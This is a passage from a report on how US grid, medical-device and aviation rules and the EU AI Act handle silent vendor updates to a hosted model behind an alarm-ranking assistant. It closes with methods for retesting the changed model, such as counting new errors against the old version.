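Now suppose the alarm assistant runs as a program on a server in the control centre and sends alarm text to a vendor's model. The vendor then replaces the model's weights. The server still has the same operating system, applications, custom code, ports and patches, so its baseline is still accurate.

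| Duty under CIP-010-4 | Effect when the vendor replaces the model |
|---|---|
| Authorise any departure from the baseline | The baseline has not changed, so nobody has to approve anything |
| Verify the software's source and integrity | The utility installs no software |
| Test before production | The standard does not call for a test, and the new model is already in use |
| Check the security controls | The standard does not call for a check, and the controls would probably pass |
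| Look for unauthorised changes every 35 days | The comparison finds no difference |

An audit would not reveal the update either. Auditors request the baseline "installed in production for this Cyber Asset", according to NERC's *CIP Evidence Request Tool Release Notes v10*. The utility can supply a complete and correct baseline that contains nothing about the model.

The consultancy Ampyx Cyber describes the same gap in *AI Change Management for Utilities*. Its examples include a vendor switching on a new feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, an employee connecting an approved tool to a new source of data, and a model update that changes the recommendation on an operator's screen. Any of these can happen without entering the utility's change queue. The consultancy recommends starting with an inventory of every AI tool, including what it connects to and how its output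 affects the work, because nobody can take responsibility for a change to a tool the utility doesn't know it has.

CIP-010 sets a minimum, so a utility can record more. For the alarm assistant, it could add the model's name with its version date, the prompt and settings, and the results of its sentinel questions on the day of approval. A failed sentinel test would then count as a departure from the baseline, and the utility could review the model under its normal change procedure, but only after the model had already changed.

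A model on the utility's own server fits the standard much better. If the utility installs an open-weight model and the software that runs it, both belong in the baseline, and neither can change until the utility changes it. The standard requires only version numbers, so the utility should also store a hash of the weights file, which would reveal whether the file had been replaced under the same name.

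### Patches and suppliers

According to *Security Patch Management* (2026), a presentation by Texas RE, the regional auditor, CIP-007-6 gives utilities two deadlines for security patches. At least every 35 days, a utility must look for newly released patches and decide which apply to its systems. Within another 35 days, it must install each applicable patch, or write or revise a dated plan for reducing the risk without it. If a utility finishes an evaluation on 1 March and a supplier releases a patch the next day, the utility has until 5 April to evaluate it and until 10 May to act.

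The deadlines assume that a supplier publishes a patch and the customer installs it. A model vendor that fixes a weakness on its own servers publishes nothing for the utility to evaluate, and the utility can't postpone the fix while testing it. The rule also covers only security patches, so the utility would have no deadline for assessing a new model that ranks alarms differently, even if the vendor announced it.

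CIP-013-2 requires a utility to have a plan for managing the cybersecurity risks of its suppliers. When it buys equipment, software or services for a covered system, its plan must address six subjects:

- notice from the vendor of security incidents that affect the product
- cooperation in responding to those incidents
- notice when a vendor's employee should no longer have access
- disclosure of known vulnerabilities
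- checks on the origin and integrity of software and patches
- control over the vendor's remote access

CIP-013's list doesn't include notice of a change in behaviour, whereas the quality standard for medical devices provides for agreements on change notices. CIP-013 also doesn't cover the actual contract terms or whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility could ask a model vendor for notice of incidents, be refused, buy the service anyway, and still comply if it had followed its plan.

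FERC found gaps in these rules and, in September 2025, ordered NERC to submit new or revised supply-chain standards within 18 months (FERC, 2025). *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes NERC's response. The draft CIP-013-4 would require a utility to repeat its risk assessment before putting a product into service if the last one is more than 24 months old for high-impact systems, or 36 months for medium-impact ones. The utility would also have to reassess vendors, products and services periodically after deployment, because their risks may have changed since the contract began.

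This is the closest that NERC's supply-chain rules come to treating a vendor's later conduct as a change. A utility could decide that a new model version triggers a reassessment, but the draft does not require that, and the reassessment would cover cybersecurity rather than the quality of the ranking. NERC has to complete the work by 21 May 2027, and the new standards would take effect at least 18 months after approval. If NERC finishes at the deadline, they can't apply before January 2029.

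### Which systems the rules cover

The CIP rules cover a device if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes of when it is needed, harm equipment the grid needs to operate reliably. NERC calls such a device a BES (bulk electric system) Cyber Asset. Many of the same rules apply to Protected Cyber Assets, which are the other devices on the same protected network, inside what NERC calls the electronic security perimeter.

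Suppose a storm trips two transmission lines and begins to overload a third. The updated assistant ranks the overload alarm ninth, and the controller takes 20 minutes to reach it. A utility could reasonably argue that the rules should not cover the assistant, because it only advises and the conventional display still showed the overload. But an auditor might not accept the point about the display, because the definition does not let a utility count redundant equipment in its favour.

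If the assistant is a BES Cyber Asset, then the vendor's servers perform part of its function, and the utility would have to extend its controls to them. It would need baselines for the vendor's machines, physical protection around them, and background checks on the people who administer them. A shared public service can't realistically provide evidence of these controls for one customer, so in practice the utility couldn't use the hosted model. If the assistant is not a BES Cyber Asset, the utility can use the hosted model without any duty under CIP-010 to control its changes.

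A device outside the perimeter can still meet the 15-minute test, which concerns what the device can do to the grid. An advisory tool on the business network that receives a copy of the alarm data would usually not meet it. If the utility instead installs the assistant's program on a computer inside the perimeter, that computer is at least a Protected Cyber Asset and needs a baseline. The supply-chain rules do not yet cover Protected Cyber Assets, so the utility would not have to verify the source of the assistant's software. In 2025, FERC ordered NERC to extend the rules to these assets.

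Ampyx Cyber accepts that many AI tools will fall outside the CIP standards and still create operational risk. For example, traders and planners could rely on a bad load forecast from a business server for a whole day, but the 15-minute test would not bring the forecasting model under CIP-010.

### Standards for the tools operators rely on

The CIP standards require a utility to prove that its security controls work, but none requires it to show that a forecast is still accurate or that an alarm ranking still makes sense. NERC's standards on real-time grid operation come closer to requiring this.

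Those standards exist because tools have failed before. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at the Ohio utility FirstEnergy stopped working, and the controllers did not know for more than an hour. They missed the early loss of several transmission lines, and the blackout that followed cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Transmission operators must make sure that a real-time assessment takes place at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010-1(i) now requires them to set quality criteria for the data and analysis behind these assessments, show controllers when quality is poor, and act on quality problems. It also requires transmission operators, and the balancing authorities that match supply with demand, to have a monitor that alerts controllers when the alarm processor fails. IRO-018-1(i) sets similar requirements for reliability coordinators, who oversee wide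 regions.

An alarm monitor would detect if the assistant stopped producing lists, but not if it produced lists in a bad order. The analysis criteria might help if the utility treated the assistant's ranking as part of its real-time assessment. The utility would then have to write a criterion for a good ranking, and could use its sentinel questions to check whether the assistant meets it. Operators normally apply these criteria to calculations such as state estimation, which combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid. They can easily check whether a state estimator has reached a solution, but a language model always returns some order, whether or not it is a good one.

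Another standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to give their controllers authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and assessment tools. A controller can therefore tell the engineers to postpone an upgrade during a storm. If the assistant counts as a monitoring tool, a vendor that updates it without notice takes that decision away from the controller, and the standard binds only the utility, not the vendor.

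### What grid operators use AI for

Most published uses involve forecasting, market analysis and paperwork. ERCOT manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, with roughly 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much energy the grid's batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other detects unusual spikes and separations in market prices. The paper presents real-time decision support for controllers as an opportunity.

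ERCOT sees language models as supportive tools under expert oversight. They could help staff work through complex data during extreme weather, but they are trained on little data specific to power systems and have no built-in knowledge of physical laws. Their output also varies, which limits their reliability in critical work, and power engineers hesitate to trust a recommendation they can't trace.

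PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., has been similarly cautious. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a series of experiments and concludes that AI's potential is enormous but "will not be fully realized overnight". In April 2025 PJM announced it would work with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company, on AI tools for processing applications to connect new power plants. If a vendor changed such a tool without notice, the tool might delay or misjudge an application, but engineers would have months to find the mistake.

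California has examples closer to daily operations. In July 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that the state's grid operator, CAISO, would pilot Genie, a generative AI product from OATI, to help staff handle outage reports. The utility PG&E announced in 2024 that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a document-search assistant from Atomic Canyon, on computers at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Because the model runs on PG&E's own premises, an outside host can't suddenly replace it. The plant's choice does not come from CIP-010, because the CIP standards exempt systems covered by the US nuclear regulator's cybersecurity rules, as NERC's *CIP-007-6* shows.

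None of these tools ranks live alarms, so the immediate risk is probably that a forecasting or outage tool changes without the operator noticing and affects decisions made hours or days ahead. That risk could grow quickly if suppliers add AI features to control-room products that utilities already own.

### The 2028 rules

The successor standards move away from the fixed baseline. In March 2026, FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved eleven revised CIP standards, mainly so that utilities can use virtual machines, software copies of a computer that can move between physical servers. A list of what is installed on each server works poorly for such systems. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) calls the changes to CIP-007 and CIP-010 the most significant for daily operations.

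Under NERC's *CIP-010-5*, a utility no longer has to keep the five-item list. It must authorise changes that alter the behaviour of a security control and verify that the control still works. The standard's examples include new software versions, different network access and changed password rules. If the control has stopped working, the utility may correct the fault or reverse the change. At least every 35 days, a high-impact control centre must check for unauthorised changes in seven areas, from software installation to the status of user accounts.

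The standard counts only the behaviour of security controls. The utility therefore has nothing to authorise when a vendor update puts a critical alarm in ninth place, because no security control has changed. A local software update that affects only the order of alarms might also need no authorisation, because the standard lets the utility decide whether the update alters a control. If the standard counted other behaviour too, it could cover a change of hosted model, since a new model behaves differently even when every version number stays the same.

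The new standards also allow an exception for systems that can't meet a requirement. NERC's example is a "black box" device that allows little configuration. The utility would document the limit and choose an equally effective alternative. FERC worried that utilities could grant themselves this exception without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to write clear criteria, make reporting mandatory and submit a yearly summary. In CIP-010-5 the exception applies to the 35-day monitoring and some vulnerability tests, but not to the duty to authorise changes, so a utility could not use it to accept unapproved changes to a covered system because the vendor's model is opaque.

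Utilities may adopt the new standards early, 6, 12 or 18 months after the FERC rule took effect. The first of these dates falls around the end of 2026. A utility that already records the AI model in its five-item baseline should be careful to keep that record when it switches to the new standards.

Another standard, CIP-015-1, will require utilities to monitor traffic inside their protected networks from 1 October 2028. It uses "baseline" to mean the normal pattern of network traffic rather than the installed software, a difference that Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) points out. Such monitoring could show that the assistant had begun sending alarms to a new address, but it would not show that the vendor had replaced the model at the old address.

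FERC sought comments on both virtualization and cloud computing in 2020, but its 2026 rule deals mainly with virtualization. Since 2024, the standards have set out how a utility can store sensitive information about its systems with an outside provider, provided the utility controls who can read it. These rules matter for alarm text but do not regulate changes to the provider's service. NERC opened a separate project on third-party cloud services in 2023. ReliabilityFirst's August 2026 letter lists approved standards awaiting enforcement, and none concern cloud services or AI. The letter does cover AI as a source of electricity demand, because NERC has issued an alert and is writing standards on data centres and other large loads.

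### Advice from the cyber agencies

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies comes closer than any NERC standard to addressing model changes, but it has no legal force. It describes every action under it as voluntary and does not override existing law.

CISA and its partners advise owners to list their AI components, log inputs and outputs, and maintain a known good state so that staff can tell when to restore a system from backup. For a hosted model, stored answers to the sentinel questions would have to serve as that state.

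According to the guidance, testing should begin on dedicated equipment, then move to realistic systems that are not in service, and reach production only after enough tests. A utility could test the alarm assistant by replaying a past storm in its training simulator. The result would hold only if the vendor still served the same model when the assistant went live, so the utility would need a fixed model version or a second check that day.

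Owners should also set thresholds for returning to conventional systems if the AI's performance or safety falls too low. The guidance gives no figures, and an operator has to derive its own. Suppose the assistant and the old fixed-priority display agree on the most urgent alarm in 96% of cases, over 500 alarm lists a day. If the lists were independent, chance alone would make the daily share vary with a standard deviation of

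$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{500}} \approx 0.009$$

or 0.9 percentage points. A common rule in industrial quality control is to act when a value is more than three standard deviations from its average, which here means agreement below about 93.4%. Lists from the same storm resemble one another, so real variation would be greater, and the utility should set the limit from its own records. A drop below the limit would justify going back to the old display until someone had looked, even though the assistant is supposed to improve on the fixed order.

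The agencies also advise operators to compare false alarms with how often real events occur. If 10 of 10,000 alarms are emergencies, and the assistant marks all 10 as urgent along with 1% of the others (about 100), one urgent mark in 11 is real. Suppose an update makes the assistant mark 3% of the others as urgent. A test that counted only missed emergencies would approve the update, because the assistant still catches all 10, but only one urgent mark in 31 would be real, and controllers may begin to ignore them.

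The guidance sets out different controls for AI that recommends actions and AI that carries them out. Recommendations should go through the plant's existing change-management process, where people decide whether to act on them. AI that changes control settings needs safety limits and points at which a person can step in, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. The agencies want staff to practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, and to keep the skills to run equipment by hand. The guidance also covers what owners should demand from vendors, including notice when the AI may give improper advice.

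The agencies prefer that operators push data out of the control network to a separate AI system, so that an attacker who takes over the AI can't use it to get into the network. NSA (2025) lists this among the guidance's key mitigations. This is sound security advice, but a utility that follows it usually moves the AI outside the perimeter, and so outside CIP-010. Change control for the model would then be voluntary.

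### European electricity rules

European grid operators also keep their own records and are themselves responsible for compliance. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires large energy companies to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. The EU's network code on cybersecurity for electricity, in force since June 2024, adds risk assessments and security controls for companies whose failure could disrupt cross-border power flows. Its requirements take effect in stages. Both sets of rules concern cybersecurity, so a utility could comply fully even if a vendor's update made its alarm ranking worse.

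## One update under three regimes, and what the EU AI Act adds

Suppose the vendor silently updates the model behind the alarm-ranking assistant, and the new model ranks some urgent alarms too low. The legal consequences depend on whether the assistant is used in a hospital, a utility or a cockpit. The hospital and utility in this comparison are in the United States. The cockpit rules are much the same there and in Europe.

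### The bedside monitor

As the device maker, the integrator must assess the update, but it can start only when it learns of the change from a notice, a test or a nurse's complaint. If the effect could be significant and no authorised plan covers it, the FDA decides. The evidence concerns clinical performance, mainly how often the assistant ranks life-threatening alarms first, compared with the version the FDA cleared.

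The new model keeps ranking alarms in the meantime, unless the integrator or the hospital switches back to the fixed-priority list. If the new ranking is worse, the integrator has to correct the device, although only the vendor can restore the old model.

### The cockpit

The update could not reach a cockpit in this form. The closest equivalent is a developer releasing a new version of an open-weight model that an assistant runs on the aircraft. The release itself changes nothing on board. To install the new version, the avionics maker would have to propose it as a change to the approved design, and the change's classification as minor or major would determine who approves it.

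Much of the evidence concerns the development process, and the evidence for a new model would probably have to cover the whole ranking function again. Pilots use the old version until a mechanic loads the approved new one. If a fault appears later, the design-approval holder identifies a safe version and airlines install it, under a binding order from the authority if necessary.

### The grid control room

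At the utility, the update may trigger no review, because NERC's configuration standard does not require utilities to record the model. If the utility has added the model to its baseline, its own staff decide whether to accept the new version, and the standard requires only evidence that security controls still work. Controllers see the new ranking until someone notices a problem. The utility has to deal with a bad ranking itself, usually by going back to the conventional display.

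| | Hospital bedside | Cockpit | Grid control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The integrator learns of the change | Any departure from the approved version | A change to a recorded item, which includes the model only if the utility chose to record it |
| Who decides | The integrator, then the FDA if the effect could be significant | The design-approval holder or the aviation authority, depending on the class of change | The utility |
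| What evidence they need | Clinical performance compared with the cleared device | Impact analysis and renewed verification under the development standard | Proof that security controls still work |
| What runs in the meantime | The new model, unless someone switches to the fixed list | The old version | The new model, unless someone switches to the conventional display |
| Who must undo a bad change | The integrator | The design-approval holder supplies the remedy and the airline installs it | The utility |
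| Form of authorisation | Case by case, or in advance through a plan | Version by version | The utility authorises and records its own changes |

### What carries over to a hosted model

Somebody in each industry can refuse a change, but a refusal keeps the new version out of service only in aviation. Suppose the assistant ranks 500 alarm lists a day, a test detects the update after one day, and the assessment takes ten more days. At the bedside, an unreviewed model will have ranked 5,500 lists, or 500 if the hospital returns to the fixed-priority list as soon as the test fails. A control room that ran the same test would get the same numbers, but the configuration standard does not require the test. In the cockpit the number is zero, but a correction also has to wait for approval, which matters when the old version is the dangerous one.

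None of the three kinds of evidence is enough by itself for a hosted model. Security checks do not test the ranking, and evidence about the development process has to come from the vendor. Clinical performance tests can miss rare emergencies, but an integrator can run them with only access to the model. Utilities could therefore adopt performance testing most easily.

Several change-control features do not require physical control of the software. An integrator can agree in advance which changes it may make and which tests they must pass. An operator can add the model's name and stored test answers to its baseline, sort changes by the harm they could do, and keep the old alarm display working.

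Other change-control features depend on having a copy of the software. Airlines could return the A320 to an earlier software version because mechanics had a copy to load, and a utility can test a conventional release in a copy of its control system. Neither is possible with a hosted model unless the vendor keeps the old version running and offers the new one alongside it. An aviation authority can order an airline to reinstall old software, but the FDA and NERC do not regulate the vendor that holds the old model. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers regains these options.

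### Which assistants are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies across industries. It places most duties on the "provider", the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, and fewer on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it. For the alarm assistant, the integrator is normally the provider and the hospital or utility is the deployer. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems and cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

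A grid assistant is high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, one of the critical-infrastructure uses in the Act's Annex III. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act on 27 July 2026, clarified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience are not safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

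Marketing the assistant as a convenience that tidies a long list would not help an integrator if a bad ranking could delay the response to an overload and cut power to a hospital. Unlike NERC's 15-minute test, the definition sets no time limit. The integrator might still claim an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a person's assessment. According to CERRE, the provider makes that judgement itself, but the national authority can overrule it.

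A bedside assistant is a medical device, so the EU AI Act classes it as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the affected uses.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to specify where product law can replace some of the Act's requirements |
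| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on monitoring after release |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to Annex III systems, including a grid assistant |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products, including a bedside assistant |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the Act as taking full effect in 2028, so the remaining 2030 deadline is for older systems.

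Other systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. An integrator that starts selling a grid assistant in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it without an assessment under the Act. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in March 2028 and this counts as a significant design change, the integrator must comply with all the high-risk rules. If the vendor doesn't announce the update, the integrator could lose the exemption without knowing it.

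### Substantial modification

A provider must show through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. After a substantial modification, the Act treats the system as new and requires another assessment. Under the Act's definition, as summarized by CERRE, a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

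A new model doesn't change the assistant's purpose, so the update is a substantial modification only if it affects compliance, for example with the accuracy requirement. If the integrator documented that the assistant puts the most urgent alarm first on 95% of test lists, a fall to 80% would probably be substantial and a fall to 94.8% probably would not, but the Act sets no threshold between them.

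The Act has a specific rule for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes in their performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The alarm assistant may not qualify, because it does not learn from use and the vendor replaces its model. But the general definition also excludes changes planned in the initial assessment, so the integrator could use that assessment to describe how it will move from one dated snapshot to the next, with tests and limits. CERRE discusses a similar case where a company swaps the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool and accuracy changes significantly. Whether this change is substantial depends on whether the initial assessment or the rule on continued learning covers the swap.

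Providers therefore have a reason to define the initial assessment broadly. They could not write that the vendor may change the model at any time, because planned changes have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. But among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently need an outside body's assessment, so the integrator of a grid assistant would judge its own plan. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a device maker's plan.

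The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to product rules, says a manufacturer doing a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. This helps less when the change is a new model, which could change any of the assistant's answers.

In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE proposes that they give examples of changes that count as substantial and changes that don't, and that they cover changes to system prompts, filters and human oversight as well as to the model. It also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, possibly with a periodic check on whether small changes have added up to a substantial one. Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series of papers, and both would benefit from lighter rules on updates. The periodic check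 would nonetheless address the same problem as the FDA's comparison with the original device.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, defines substantial modification in a similar way. Draft guidance on that law treated an update as substantial if it brought new or greater risks that the original risk assessment had not anticipated. The Commission has since announced guidance for manufacturers in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The same test could apply to AI, but the risks it covers are cyberattacks, and an update that makes alarm rankings worse involves no attack.

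### Chains of systems and live trials

An update can also degrade a product that nobody has touched. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates its model under a declared plan, and the scores become more accurate for elderly patients. The ward system now receives scores that differ from those its maker tested it on, and its alarms may get worse. If the alarm assistant ranked those alarms, its list would change too, although neither its integrator nor its vendor had changed anything. No single product has undergone a substantial modification, and it is unclear who is responsible for the combination.

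Vendors also try out new versions on a share of live traffic. If a vendor sent one alarm list in ten to an unreleased model, a regulator could treat this as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE wants guidance on how to classify such trials.

### When someone else becomes the provider

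An operator can take on the provider's duties without meaning to. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy), this happens when an operator puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A utility that builds an alarm assistant on a general-purpose chatbot would be changing the chatbot's purpose in this way. The position is less clear if controllers paste alarm lists into a chatbot the utility licensed for office work. CERRE raises the same doubt about human-resources staff who use a general assistant to summarise job applications.

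Read literally, the rule on substantial modification could even make the model vendor the provider. It applies to third parties that substantially modify a high-risk system already on the market, and a vendor that swaps the model changes how the assistant behaves. The integrator would then stop being the provider, and responsibility for alarm ranking would pass to a company that may never have seen an alarm list. The vendor would argue that it changed its own model and not the assistant. That seems the stronger argument, since the integrator chose to build on a component that someone else can alter, but the Act does not expressly settle the point.

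### What the vendor owes the integrator

The 2026 amendments strengthened the integrator's position. A company that supplies part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The amended article expressly includes AI models, and its exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. Breaking the rule can now lead to a fine. The duty takes effect only when the other high-risk rules do, in December 2027 for a grid assistant and August 2028 for a bedside assistant.

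The article does not mention notice of updates. CERRE finds that the Act largely does not address how companies in the supply chain should tell one another about modifications. An integrator can argue that it cannot assess a change it does not know about, so an agreement that lets it comply has to include notice. A vendor could answer that the integrator's own monitoring is enough.

When responsibility passes to a new provider, the original provider must also hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. CERRE considers it unclear whether a company that has done so could still owe the written agreement. A line in the terms of service may also not be enough. datalawgy reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's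 intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider's marketing or examples promote them, even if the terms exclude them.

Vendors of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, but meeting them would not show that a new version still ranks alarms well. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* proposes a full risk assessment for updates that add capabilities, features or platforms, and a simplified one or none for minor performance improvements. For an alarm assistant, the minor improvements may be the greater concern because they can reorder the alarms. The article also calls for standard public documentation of every model change, which would help operators more than its tiered assessments.

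### Monitoring after release

The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it in service, under a written plan that is part of the technical documentation. This monitoring is the Act's requirement most likely to catch a silent update. The amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the plan, and the Commission's guidance will include a voluntary one instead. For the alarm assistant, the plan could include a daily run of the sentinel questions.

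### Device law and aviation law

The maker of a bedside assistant in the EU must satisfy both the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation, but goes through one conformity assessment. The notified body follows the device procedure and checks the AI requirements as part of it. The two laws still have separate tests for changes, so a new model could be a significant change under the Medical Device Regulation without being a substantial modification under the AI Act. A change plan written for the FDA could be a useful starting point for the EU assessment, although FDA authorisation has no legal effect in the EU.

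The Commission may limit some AI Act requirements for devices where device law gives equal protection. One article it may limit covers suppliers' agreements, so device makers could end up with a weaker claim on model vendors than utilities have.

The *EU AI Act* has little direct effect on aircraft. Article 108 requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain aviation rules on AI safety components, and the amendments extended this to more of aviation law. These requirements include risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The aviation clauses do not refer to the Act's separate provisions on substantial modification, on who becomes the provider or on suppliers' agreements, so each new version of a cockpit assistant still needs approval under aviation's own rules.

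## Testing the changed system again

Revalidation means showing that a changed system is still fit for its intended use. For the alarm-ranking assistant, that mostly means testing how well it ranks alarms. After a silent update, staff should switch to the fixed-priority list before testing starts.

### The procedure

These steps assume that the integrator can still access both versions. This is usually possible when a vendor announces a replacement, but rarely after a silent update. Without access to the old version, the integrator has to use the answers stored at the last approval instead.

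1. Rank the use by consequence. Someone who knows the ward, cockpit or control room writes down the worst plausible result of a wrong answer. Ranking live alarms comes near the top and drafting shift notes near the bottom, even if the same model does both.

2. Choose the depth of testing, which depends on the consequence and on which layer of the serving stack changed.

3. Freeze a private test set. Staff draw the cases from their own records and agree the right order before they see either version's answers. Nobody adds, drops or relabels a case until the comparison is over.

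4. Run both versions on the same cases, several times each, with the same settings as in live service.

5. Count the new errors, the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Look separately at subgroups, such as children, and at rare severe cases.

6. Test the whole product, including the prompt, the code that reads the model's answer and the people who act on the list.

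7. Run the new version in shadow, feeding it live alarms while staff see only the old version's list.

8. Release it in stages, with written rules for when to stop.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning the frozen test set automatically whenever the provider, the model version, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or much of the document library changes. The set should be small and include the core tasks and every earlier failure. The old and new versions don't have to produce identical text. For the alarm assistant, output that swaps two trivial alarms would pass, but output that misses an alarm would fail.

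### Why a better average can hide new errors

Suppose the frozen set holds 2,000 alarms, each stored with the others that sounded at the same time.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 1,840 | 60 |
| Old version wrong | 80 | 20 |

The old version ranks 1,900 alarms correctly (95%) and the new one 1,920 (96%). The gain of 20 is the difference between 80 repairs and 60 new errors. The new-error rate is

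$$\frac{\text{old right and new wrong}}{\text{all cases}} = \frac{60}{2000} = 3\%$$

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a study of image recognition, uses this definition and calls it the negative flip rate. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the 1,900 cases that the old version got right, which gives 3.2%. The two figures are close only because the old version was nearly always right. If the old version had been right only half the time, the second figure would be double the first. A supplier that quotes a new-error rate should therefore also state the denominator.

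Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, recommend two scores. The first is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version keeps, here 1,840 of 1,900, or 96.8%. The second is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, here 20 of 80, or 25%. The second score is the worrying one, because nurses have never had to catch the other three-quarters of the new version's errors.

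Retraining a model can introduce new errors even when nothing is deliberately changed. Srivastava's team trained a simple credit-scoring model twice on identical data, changing only the random seed. Over 25 repetitions, the second model got wrong an average of 5.5% of the cases the first had got right. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. Even replacing an early network with a far more accurate one brought new errors on 3% of images.

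Training can reduce the new errors an update introduces. Yan's team penalised a new model for departing from the old one, most heavily on images the old one had got right. New errors fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images, and the overall error rate barely changed. Only the company that trains the model can do this, and a vendor with thousands of customers has no particular reason to preserve the answers one hospital relies on.

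An average can also hide where the new errors fall. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 alarms come from children, and the old version ranked 95 of these correctly. If 30 of the 60 new errors and none of the repairs are among these 100 alarms, accuracy for children drops from 95% to 65% while the overall score rises by a point. *CASPER* (2026), a paper on retesting systems built on language models, favours judging an update by groups of related cases like this one, because a single failed case may be noise and an average over the whole set is too coarse.

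### When staff have learned the old mistakes

A nurse who has worked with an AI assistant for a year knows roughly when to overrule it. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested how an update affects that knowledge. They paid online workers to play a game in which an AI adviser judged whether boxes were defective. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could also work out the answer themselves, which earned nothing. The adviser was right 80% of the time, so a player who always accepted its advice would break even. To make money, players had to learn the pattern in its errors, for example that it failed on blue squares.

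Halfway through the 150 rounds, the team raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. One group's adviser kept its old error pattern, another's made fewer errors and no new ones, and a third's made errors where the old one had made none. Players in the third group earned less than they would have with the old adviser, because they had to learn the new error pattern. Updates without new errors raised earnings.

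The game's players could not become experts in the task, whereas a nurse can recognise some bad rankings unaided, so new errors may do less harm in a hospital. But a language model's errors follow no rule as simple as "blue squares", so real users may need longer to relearn them. The experiment is good evidence that new errors do more harm than would be expected from their number, but it gives no estimate of the harm on a ward.

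Bansal's team also retrained models on real records. When they increased the training data for a simple model predicting deaths in hospital from 200 examples to 5,000, its overall performance improved, but it kept only 40% of its earlier correct predictions. Adding a penalty for new errors during training made updates more compatible, and the first gains in compatibility caused little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) fitted the penalty to each user's history, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, with a spread of 17 points either way. Personalized models suit a ward badly because nurses on one shift need to see the same list.

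Before release, the integrator can test how the update affects staff response times. Nurses or controllers work through stored emergencies in a simulator, some with the old alarm list and some with the new, and the integrator records how long they take to reach the right patient or line. Staff should also see the new errors, because it helps a nurse more to know that the updated system underrates alarms from infusion pumps than that it is one point more accurate.

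### New errors in recent language models

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 public test questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed only if the difference was statistically significant and the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on an instruction-following test rose by 1.9 points, with results improving on 11.3% of the questions and worsening on 8.3%. All nine comparisons in the study showed reliable changes in both directions. Xu and Wu chose tests that the models neither always passed nor always failed, so an operator with an easier task should expect lower rates of change.

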